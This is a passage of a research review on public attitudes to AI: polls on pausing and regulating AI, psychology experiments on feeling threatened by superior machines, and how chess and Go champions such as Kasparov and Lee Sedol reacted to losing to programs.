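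*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

In focus groups, people often talked about respect and about how replaceable they felt. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the worry about jobs is largely about personal value and dignity, partly because Americans were worried even though unemployment was only 4.2%. The focus groups support this conclusion a little, but the unemployment rate doesn't, because people who worry about AI are mostly worried about jobs they might lose later.

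### What people want done

Americans want AI companies to slow down and to answer to someone outside the company. It is less clear how many want a full pause, and the number varies with the choices pollsters offer.

Three polls besides Quinnipiac's and Politico's covered this. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, and The Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters.

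| Survey | Question or proposal | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of US companies | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Would slowing AI down be good or bad? | 55% good; 13% bad |
| Politico, in Landymore | Is AI now advanced enough to justify a pause? | 48% yes |
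| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful; 20% rapid |

Support for stopping or pausing AI ranges from 30% to almost two-thirds. The lowest figure comes from the pollster that offered slowing down as an alternative, and the highest from a campaign group that wants a prohibition. Many people who support a pause when asked about one would probably settle for a slowdown. In the September CBS poll, very few wanted to stop AI completely.

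Independent safety standards for AI companies are more popular than any change in the pace of AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet such standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This result is more impressive than the 91% who called "guardrails" important, because that question mentioned no drawback.

People agree less about who should supervise AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey put the companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists.

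Many of the same people also want their country to stay ahead. When Reuters and Ipsos made respondents choose a priority, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. But CBS found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. People who want both slower development and a lead over China can have both only if the two countries slow down together or America's lead is large enough. Polls that leave out China tend to overstate how much delay people would accept.

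People are stricter still when AI makes decisions about individuals. The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026. Fewer than 1 in 10 would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in those decisions at all. Yet 72% had used a major AI tool, so many people who use AI evidently don't want it making these decisions about them.

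This may be the closest current polling comes to showing that people would object to being ruled even by a kind superintelligence, but it is weak evidence. People might refuse to let today's systems decide on parole only because those systems make mistakes. To find out whether they object to being judged by a machine, a pollster would have to ask about one that made better decisions than any parole board.

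### Do warnings about catastrophe change minds?

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn people of extinction or of everyday harms such as lost jobs and biased decisions. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. So the critics' fear looks mistaken, at least in the short term, though the experiments didn't test the effect of years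 of news about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues instead studied which warnings might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Using a method called maximum difference scaling, they showed each person four messages at a time, asked them to pick the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. A message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

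Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

The method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important. For the same reason, it can't measure how alarming any message is. Even if everyone found all 18 terrifying, one would still rank last. The researchers also didn't observe anyone signing a petition.

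The ranking of themes is also less reliable than the ranking of messages, since each theme had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning people picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk might also have ranked higher with better-written messages.

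The two studies are compatible, because a warning about extinction can make people more worried about extinction and still move them less than a warning about their job. That order seems to have held through the events of 2026. In July, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reported that voters who had to choose were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. In Ipsos's October poll, extinction again ranked last among the risks. Trippenbach and colleagues also argued that existential risk is too remote and abstract to engage the public, but that claim looks less secure now that 73% say they are concerned about it.

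Neither study tested a message about subordination, so nobody knows whether a message such as "machines will make you feel second-rate" or "machines will run your country well, without asking you" would do better or worse than a warning about extinction.

### How psychologists measure AI anxiety

Psychologists who design questionnaires can often distinguish between fears more finely than pollsters can. They usually write many statements and ask people how strongly they agree with each. They then use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who worry about learning to use one AI product also tend to worry about learning to use others, the statements about those worries form a group, which the researchers name. They drop statements that fit no group.

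The technique can only group statements that someone wrote. However many people worry about coming second to a machine, no group for status will appear if nobody includes a statement about it.

A few of the 21 statements in Wang and Wang's Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale touch on subordination, although the scale has no separate group for it. Respondents say whether they are afraid that AI "may replace humans", that it "may get out of control and malfunction" and that it "may lead to robot autonomy". The statement about replacement is in the group on jobs, but it could also describe a fear of being unneeded. The one about getting out of control combines two different worries, because a machine could take charge while working perfectly. Two other statements in the jobs group are about becoming dependent on AI, which could lead to a gradual loss of control.

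Someone who gave the three closest statements the highest rating and all the others the lowest would score only 39 out of 147, which would make them appear very calm.

Li and Huang (2020), in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*, divide AI anxiety into eight kinds:

- privacy violations
- biased behaviour
- job replacement
- learning
- existential risk
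- ethical violations
- artificial consciousness
- lack of transparency

They start from a theory about how people acquire fears, for example from bad experiences, from watching others or from what others tell them. The theory is helpful for thinking about superintelligence because nobody has met one, so any fear of it must come from something other than direct experience. Anxiety about existential risk overlaps with the fear of a hostile ruler, and anxiety about artificial consciousness seems closer to identity threat, the worry that humans will stop being distinctive. There is no separate category for the fear of being ignored, or of being outranked by a machine that stays obedient.

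### What the answers leave open

Human control of AI is the most popular demand that sounds like a protest against subordination. About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to ensure it, but they could give pollsters that same answer for quite different reasons. One person might expect an uncontrolled AI to kill people, another might expect it to take jobs, and a third might hate the thought of taking orders from software.

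Others might distrust AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to increase the companies' own power. These people may fear being subordinated to the humans who own AI, and that fear would be worse if AI obeyed its owners perfectly.

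People also use "control" to mean things that have little to do with whether humanity stays in charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's pollster describes workers who want control over their careers. She also reports that 86% of business owners and senior executives think full ownership and control of their AI systems and data should be a priority.

A better survey would describe complete futures and vary one feature at a time. The four imagined futures already do much of this, but it would help to add two for comparison, one in which AI stops improving and one in which a superior machine exists but nobody ever switches it on. Each respondent would read that the future will definitely happen, that their income is secure and, except in the hostile ruler's future, that their family is safe. They would then rate how bad that future would be, from 0 (not bad at all) to 10 (as bad as they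 can imagine).

| Future | Wording for respondents |
|---|---|
| No further progress | AI never gets better than it is today. |
| Unused superior | Scientists build a machine that could outdo every human at everything. Nobody ever switches it on. |
| Obedient superior | The machine does almost everything better than people. It always follows the instructions of an elected government. |
| Indifferent superior | The machine pursues its own projects far away. It never harms people and never responds to them. |
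| Kind ruler | The machine makes society's most important decisions and makes them well. Nobody can overrule it. |
| Hostile ruler | The machine makes society's most important decisions and makes them against people's interests. Nobody can overrule it. |

Suppose someone rates a halt to progress 0, the unused superior 1, the obedient superior 3, the kind ruler 6 and the hostile ruler 10. Being outranked adds only 1 point. Putting the machine to work adds 2, perhaps because this person would miss being useful. Being ruled adds 3, and being mistreated adds 4. A person with wounded pride would give the unused superior a high score, and later scores would rise slowly. Subtracting scores this way assumes that the fears add up, which may not be true, but even a rough version would be more informative than another question about human control.

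To measure distrust of companies, the survey could randomly tell some respondents that the obedient machine follows a large technology company instead of an elected government. If the rating jumps, respondents object to the people giving the orders. Another group could read about a kind ruling council of brilliant humans. Anyone who finds the council just as bad as a kind machine ruler objects to being ruled without a say, whether by humans or machines.

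People who have just rated one future may adjust their next rating to look consistent, so it would be safer to show each person only one, though this requires a larger sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of around 3 points, as is usual on such scales, detecting a half-point difference between two futures takes about 565 people per future. The six futures would need about 3,400 people, and adding the company and the council would bring the total to about 4,500, fewer than Rutgers surveyed in July.

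The hardest problem is that people may not believe the description. Someone who reads that a machine rules kindly and can't be overruled may still expect it to become harmful, in which case their score measures fear of harm. The survey should therefore ask afterwards how likely they think the machine is to stay kind. If even people who are sure it would stay kind give it a high score, they object to something other than the danger.

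## Does being outdone by a machine threaten people's sense of worth?

Being outdone by a machine can threaten people's sense of worth, but the effect in experiments is usually modest, and losing to another person often feels worse. Psychologists have no real superintelligence to test with, so they have told volunteers that a robot can beat humans at chess, that an AI has just beaten them at word puzzles, or that a machine is about to take their job.

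### Robots that look human

Yogeeswaran and colleagues tested whether people feel threatened by any robot that outperforms humans or only by one that also looks human. They showed 311 American adults a four-minute, documentary-style video about progress in robotics. Roughly half saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, modeled on its engineer. The rest saw the same interview with NAO, a robot with a head and limbs that nobody would mistake for a person. Within each group, some people heard that the robots could lift weights, play tennis, play chess and solve problems, while others heard that the robots could do all this better than humans.

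Participants then rated statements about robots in general, for example that robots cause job losses (realistic threat) or that advances in robotics threaten human uniqueness (identity threat). They also rated their support for government-funded robotics research.

| What participants saw | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
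| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The android's superiority increased both kinds of threat and reduced support for research. Identity threat rose by 0.69 points, or about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), slightly below the 0.5 that psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. NAO's superiority had no statistically reliable effect on any measure, although Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superior ability to matter whatever the robot looked like.

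One suggested explanation for the result is that when an android outperforms humans, neither looks nor ability sets humans apart any more, whereas people may see a robot like NAO as a useful machine that humans control. Films could also explain the result, since they often show androids fighting humans.

The experiment is weaker evidence about NAO than it looks. People in the comparison groups also heard that the robot played chess, and by 2016 many presumably knew that machines play it better than humans do, so the extra claim of superiority may have added little. The NAO groups were also so small that the results are compatible with a real increase in identity threat of up to about 0.4 points. All the statements were about robots and humanity, so the experiment didn't measure whether viewers felt worse about themselves.

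If looks matter this much, a superintelligence in a data centre might trouble people less than an android would. But both robots in the video spoke the same words in the same voice, so the experiment didn't test the effect of humanlike speech, which is the main way today's chatbots resemble people.

### Losing to a machine yourself

*Head and Heart*, a doctoral dissertation by Grundke (2023), includes two experiments in which people themselves lost to a machine, or at least believed they had. Grundke was interested in status threat, the feeling that one's rank or worth falls because another performs better.

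In the first experiment, 104 German students joined a video call with a NAO robot and did 40 word puzzles in five rounds. For each puzzle, they chose which of five words best fitted a given pair. Some students received fake results showing that NAO had contributed more than they had in four of the five rounds, and the others received fake results showing the opposite. Whoever contributed more would get priority in a raffle for 25 euros, which NAO would have received as an electricity voucher.

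Students who thought they had lost scored 3.64 for status threat on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.56 for those who thought they had won, a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 589 German adults did similar puzzles online alongside an AI that had no body. Those who lost to it scored 2.96 and those who won scored 2.39, a difference of only 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen loser would feel more threatened than a randomly chosen winner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if losing made no difference.

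Even the losers' averages are below 4, the middle of the scale. On balance, they disagreed that the machine threatened their status.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Students who lost to NAO also read that the institute should prefer robots to humans for such tasks in future. They then rated statements, including that the robot would soon have higher status at work than they would. A student could agree with that statement without feeling hurt, because the institute had more or less announced it.

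Losing didn't put people off the machine either. The students who lost solved about as many puzzles in the last two rounds as those who won, and were about as willing to work with NAO again. In the online experiment, people were more willing to work with the AI if it had beaten them (4.79 compared with 4.12). In both experiments, people who felt more threatened were also somewhat more willing to work with the machine. Grundke's explanation is that people want a useful partner, and what makes the machine useful also makes it threatening. The online data fit this well, since perceived usefulness predicted willingness to work with the AI much better than status threat did.

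Nobody in either experiment lost to another human, as Grundke acknowledges, so the experiments can't show whether people mind losing to a machine in particular or just mind losing.

### Would you rather lose your job to a robot?

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, compared machines with human rivals, and their results are the best evidence that being replaced by a machine can hurt less than being replaced by a person. They asked people to imagine a company about to replace workers with either new employees or robots. They randomly assigned participants either to think about other people's jobs or to imagine losing their own, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot over being replaced by a human?* (2019).

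*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of participants preferred human replacements when the jobs belonged to other people, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own job. Big Think reports the same reversal, with figures of 62% and 37% for a sample of 300 people.

Granulo and colleagues found the reversal again when they asked how sad, angry or frustrated people would feel. The Technical University of Munich's press release *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) describes eleven studies of over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. It adds that the pattern also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed, so it isn't just a mistake people make when they imagine being fired.

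Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal through self-worth. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people. Someone who loses a job to another worker may conclude that the other worker is better than they are, which is easier to avoid when the replacement is a robot. Participants also felt less threatened when the new employee relied on AI, probably because they could credit the newcomer's success to the technology.

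People found robots more threatening than human workers to their economic future, though. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, they realised that they might never match a robot's abilities and that their skills might become obsolete. A worker who loses out to a more skilled human can at least hope to catch up. When people thought about their own job, the smaller threat to their self-worth outweighed the extra worry about money.

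Self-worth may not explain the whole reversal. An onlooker who prefers human replacements may want somebody to have the job. A person about to lose that job has less reason to want this, particularly for the person replacing them.

People who preferred to lose to a robot may still be unhappy about losing to one, because they were choosing between two bad outcomes. And 40% preferred to lose to a person.

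The result nevertheless challenges the assumption that being outdone by a more capable rival always hurts more. A robot that can do one accountant's job can probably do every accountant's job, so each accountant keeps their place among the others. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might damage an individual's self-worth less than a brilliant new colleague would. People could still feel humbled "as a species", as Turing predicted, because someone can feel fine about themselves and be sad that humans no longer come first. Granulo and colleagues measured threats to the self, so their results don't show how common that sadness is.

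These studies also date from 2019, when few people had talked to a machine that could do office work. If people's self-worth is protected because they don't see machines as rivals, that protection may weaken as machines come to seem more like colleagues.

### Help from an AI

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) studied a machine that acts like a colleague. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor for help, while others imagined one of them offering it unasked. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence." Higher average ratings mean a greater threat to the self.

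| Helper | Participant asked for help | Helper offered unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Help from either Taylor or ChatGPT was more threatening when people hadn't asked for it, presumably because unrequested help suggests that they aren't coping. There was no reliable difference between the two helpers in that case. But when people had asked for help, ChatGPT was more threatening than Taylor by about half a standard deviation.

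So machines don't always hurt people's sense of worth less than other people do. Harari and Amir think help from Taylor is easier to accept because colleagues usually exchange favours, and Taylor may need one later. Another possible explanation is that asking a colleague for ideas is normal teamwork, whereas asking a chatbot might feel like admitting that you can't do your job. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

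In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI in PowerPoint that either waited for a request, offered to help, or attached a draft presentation without asking. They found the offer about as threatening as the uninvited draft (2.93 and 2.84), and both more threatening than help on request (2.47). This suggests that a superior but obedient AI might bother people less if it also waited for them to ask for help.

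In Harari and Amir's study, people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, whereas in Grundke's they were slightly more willing to work with the machine. This is probably because Grundke's participants had just learned how well the machine did, so they had a reason to want it on their side. Harari and Amir's participants only imagined being offered help and never saw whether it was any good.

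For the same reason, the two experiments are more about what help implies than about being outdone. But Harari and Amir cite a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues in which unrequested AI help lowered people's confidence in their competence, particularly when the AI was very knowledgeable. This suggests that unrequested help hurts people's confidence more when the AI is superior.

### Losing one's position at work

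People who work with AI don't seem very worried about their rank. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation about four ways AI might threaten them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average level of worry was about 2.2 for losing status or position, 2.3 for losing control over their work, 2.7 for losing skills or expertise, and 3.2 for AI bringing more tasks and responsibilities.

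Junior employees were more concerned about status than senior ones, with analysts averaging 2.31 and directors 1.84. If the fear were mainly about how far one could fall, directors should have been the most worried. Directors may feel that their position is safe, or that AI will mostly do the work of people below them.

Reich and colleagues also looked at whether the fear of losing status predicted how people used AI. People with more of this fear were slightly less likely to use AI, used it a little less often and had used it for a slightly shorter time, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes a consistent negative relationship between this fear and deeper use, which overstates the evidence because each of the three results could be due to chance.

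The averages may be too low. Most of the researchers worked for technology companies, and employees may not want to tell a workplace survey that they feel threatened. The survey also covered a single organisation at one point in time, so it can't show whether fear keeps people away from AI or using AI makes them less afraid. But if fear of losing status to AI were widespread and intense at work, a survey of over 2,000 people should probably have found more of it.

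### Redefining what makes humans special

People can also protect their sense of worth by changing what they take pride in. Social psychologists call this "social creativity" when a group that compares badly with others in one area starts to value an area in which it does better. A school with a weak football team, for example, might start to take more interest in its orchestra.

In a preliminary study for *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that an AI's victory over a human champion at the board game Go threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. They propose that if people can no longer base their pride on reasoning, they will value other human attributes instead.

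The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a similar idea in 2023, in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using logic and language, and those people see as distinctively human, such as having a personality, morality and relationships. In one study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect".

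The trees were a sensible control, because reading about any impressive non-human thing might make people think harder about what humans are. But the AI effect doesn't by itself show that anyone felt hurt. Someone who learns that crows make tools might reasonably, not defensively, stop thinking of toolmaking as the essence of humanity. Santoro and Monin's participants may likewise have reasoned that logic can't be what makes humans special if computers have it too.

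Researchers could test whether the AI effect comes from defensiveness or reasoning by reminding some participants beforehand of things they value about themselves or about humanity. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, and it often makes people less defensive. If the effect shrank, people would probably be protecting their pride. If it stayed the same, they would more likely be updating their idea of what humans are.

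People might also run out of other attributes to base their worth on. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes how a machine that seems to have social and emotional abilities can lead people to treat employees worse. People attribute a humanlike mind to the machine, but a lesser one than a person's, and their view of real employees then shifts down towards it. When the machine had abilities that no human could have, people noticed the contrast instead, and the effect weakened. A machine that is obviously unlike a human may therefore threaten human dignity less than one that seems nearly human, which fits the results for the android and NAO.

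### When superiority hurts

A machine's superiority seems to hurt most when people see the machine as something like a peer and it beats them at something they care about. Older research on how people compare themselves with each other points to the same two conditions, and Grundke designed her experiments to meet both. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, but hardly anyone feels diminished by them, because people don't see them as peers and few take pride in doing arithmetic.

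It also seems to matter whether a loss reflects on the person individually. Unrequested help can suggest that someone is struggling, and a human replacement can suggest that someone better was available. A robot that replaces a whole department reflects much less on any one worker, even if it leaves them all poorer.

People can even feel better about themselves after comparing themselves with a machine. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people became more confident in their own creativity when they believed that a creative work came from AI rather than from another person, most likely because they considered AI a weak rival at creative work. If so, the extra confidence would last only as long as that belief.

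Superintelligence would remove that comfort, because it would surpass people at creative work too. Someone who had stopped taking pride in logic and started taking pride in judgement or wit would have to find another source of pride. They could still value things that don't depend on being the best, such as being somebody's mother, and a superintelligence would outdo everyone else too. But if only some people controlled it, people's relative standing would change, and the evidence on human rivals suggests that this could hurt more than the machine's superiority.

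These experiments mostly measured reactions within minutes of a video, an article or a defeat, so they can't show whether the feeling lasts. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use AI routinely still feel threatened by its advances or have got used to them.

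## How did people react when machines actually overtook them?

Most professional chess and Go players carried on after machines overtook them, and they now train with programs they can't beat. The two champions who lost most publicly took it hard. Garry Kasparov accused his opponent's makers of cheating but kept competing for years. Lee Sedol blamed himself, stopped enjoying Go and eventually retired.

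In the laboratory studies, people who lost to a machine felt only modestly threatened, but they lost at word puzzles they had no reason to care about. The cases of Kasparov and Lee are a useful check on that finding because both men were beaten at what they had done best since childhood.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard time controls, according to the Computer History Museum's *Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue project manager C.J. Tan* (1997). Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier, and he won the first game of this one. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* recounts that Deep Blue's play in the second game shook him so badly that he resigned in a position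 that may have been a draw.

After the last game, Kasparov said he was ashamed of how he had played. He also said, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid." This fear is different from hurt pride, and it may have rested on a mistake. The statistician Nate Silver has suggested that Kasparov mistook a move caused by a software bug for a sign of superior intelligence. If so, Kasparov's belief that the machine was far above him harmed him more than its actual strength did.

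That August, Kasparov told a press conference that the match was a scam and that four grandmasters had interfered, the Croatian news agency Hina reported. As evidence, he said that the computer had sometimes taken 13 minutes over a move instead of the programmed three. He demanded a rematch, but IBM declined and retired Deep Blue. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he kept up the accusation for nearly 20 years and withdrew it in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*.

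Kasparov's accusation that several grandmasters had helped Deep Blue cheat would have protected his pride, since it meant he had not really lost to a machine. But he may simply have believed it. Deep Blue was a secretive company's prototype, and he never got the chance to play it again.

Kasparov was much quicker to work with computers than to forgive the one that had beaten him. In 1998, he organised a match in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a chess program during the game, a format he called "Advanced Chess". Grundke's volunteers were likewise more willing to work with an AI that had beaten them, though Kasparov had much more reason for resentment.

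In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, quoted in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010), Garry Kasparov called it his luck, "perhaps my bad luck", to have been champion when computers overtook people. By then he seemed more interested in what people and computers could do together. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* includes his description of a tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at directing their machines. That was encouraging at the time, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds little.

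### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Lee had won 18 international titles when he played AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, in Seoul in March 2016. The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), which carries a New York Times interview, reports that he accepted the match because he thought it would be fun, and that it hadn't occurred to him he might lose. He lost four games to one, in front of more than 200 million viewers.

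After his third straight loss, which decided the match, Lee said he felt powerless. But he insisted that the defeat was his own and "not the defeat of human beings", GBH (2016) reported. Unlike most people who imagine losing a job to a robot, Lee compared himself with the machine and took its victory as a personal failure. He had also agreed to represent humanity in front of the world, which few people who lose their jobs have to do.

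Lee won the fourth game with a move that became famous, but he had mixed feelings about it. He told an audience in 2026 that he would never have played it against a person. He had gone against his principles in the hope of triggering a bug, according to a Korean newspaper report, *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어* (김, 2026).

When Lee retired in November 2019, he gave a reason that was plainly about rank. He would not be at the top even if he became the best human player, he said, because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN (2019) carried the remark). AI was probably not the only reason. Lee had also been in a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association over fees, and The Next Web's *World champion Go player retires* (2019) noted that he didn't deny its influence. ("Baduk" is the Korean name for Go.)

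Lee Sedol's later accounts put more weight on the loss of a role, which is closer to the fear of being unneeded than to the fear of coming second. In 2024, he said that losing to AI had meant his "entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy Go, which he had learned as an art, an expression of a player's personality. By August 2026, he was laughing as he called himself the first person to lose his job in the age of AI, according to 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*. He explained that he had wanted to advance Go and inspire others, and saw no way to do that once he had to follow a machine.

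Lee has also warned about losing control, saying at a Google event in April 2026 that people should be careful not to let AI take the lead in their thinking (경향신문, *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌···“AI로 새로운 르네상스” “생각 주도권 뺏겨선 안 돼”*, 2026). He has now expressed all three fears over a decade, although nothing about his defeat changed. People's explanations of why a machine's superiority bothers them may be less stable than researchers assume when they use a questionnaire.

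Despite his bitterness, he calls it an honour to have been the first to face AlphaGo and says he would play again. He now lectures at a university and has written books and designed board games. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes him using an AI system to build a Go program in about 20 minutes and cheerfully conceding that a human would struggle to beat it. An AI start-up organised that event, so his good mood there may be weak evidence of how he feels. He also said there that "the human game can continue", because a person's moves carry personality and emotion.

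### What happened to chess and Go

People have kept playing games after machines overtook them, and chess in particular has thrived. In a 2010 essay quoted in *Kasparov's New Game* (Kimer, 2010), Kasparov wondered whether chess was "the wrong game for the times" now that poker was everywhere. Twelve years later, Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. The pandemic and a popular television series had a lot to do with that, and many members rarely play. Still, people evidently don't need to believe that humans are the best at chess to enjoy playing it or watching others play.

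The evidence about Go's popularity is weaker. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes players as enthusiastic about AlphaGo's style and says the matches created much new interest in the game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the new programs a boon to Go because they brought publicity and gave players excellent teaching tools. Publicity in 2016 doesn't show that the newcomers were still playing in 2026. Just after Lee's defeat, Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, thought the match had promoted Go but that it did not seem good for professionals, according to the Associated Press' *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat* (2016).

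Professionals lost their position as the highest authorities on Go. No human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and on the standard formula a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. When a Japanese program beat three Taiwanese professionals in all seven of their games, one of them, Chun-Hsun Chou, said that he used to advise Go programs and that they now advised him. His comment appears in *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018).

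*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's preferred move. They measured the quality of the player's move as 100 minus the difference between the two, in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

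The quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues compared the first historically new move in each game with the other moves, adjusting for the player and how far into the game each move came. New moves were about 0.61 points worse than the others before the programs arrived, and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

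The Go players did more than repeat the computer's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would not help. Shin and colleagues leave open whether new moves caused the improvement or merely accompanied it.

AI fairly clearly caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Younger players gained more than older ones. In 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), Lee says the best players gained most because they use AI better, which has widened the gap between them and the rest. A machine that outplays everyone can therefore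 still change how people rank against one another.

None of this refutes Lee's complaint that Go has lost something, because a player can get better at the game and still find it less meaningful. He says players now study with an answer sheet, although art shouldn't have right answers. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often players choose the same move as an algorithm. Shin and colleagues measured novelty against past games, so novelty can increase even if current players increasingly play alike.

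Spectators seem to have got used to AI. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, analysed about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary on YouTube from 2016 to 2025. In a sample of recent broadcasts by established channels, a graph of the AI's estimate of who was winning was on screen about 98% of the time. But commentators explicitly mentioned the AI or its figures in only 2.63% of sentences, and they had come to quote the figures without naming the source. That could mean they no longer mind the AI, or just that they don't need to read out a graph viewers can already see.

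We would learn more about how ordinary Go professionals feel from interviews with them. The Korean novelist Chang Kang-myoung interviewed about thirty for a 2025 book whose title means "the future that came first", his phrase for what happened to the Go world. The book is journalism rather than a systematic study, and people who left the game quietly are hard to find. When members of a Go players' forum remarked that chess had survived computers perfectly well, another member replied in *Lee Sedol retires from the KBA* that any number of chess players may have given up, but nobody hears from them any more.

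### Mathematicians and programmers

Mathematicians and programmers started to have a similar experience in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems began to produce research-level proofs and, at some laboratories, most of the code. Like Go players, they had mixed first reactions, and often the same person was both pleased and worried.

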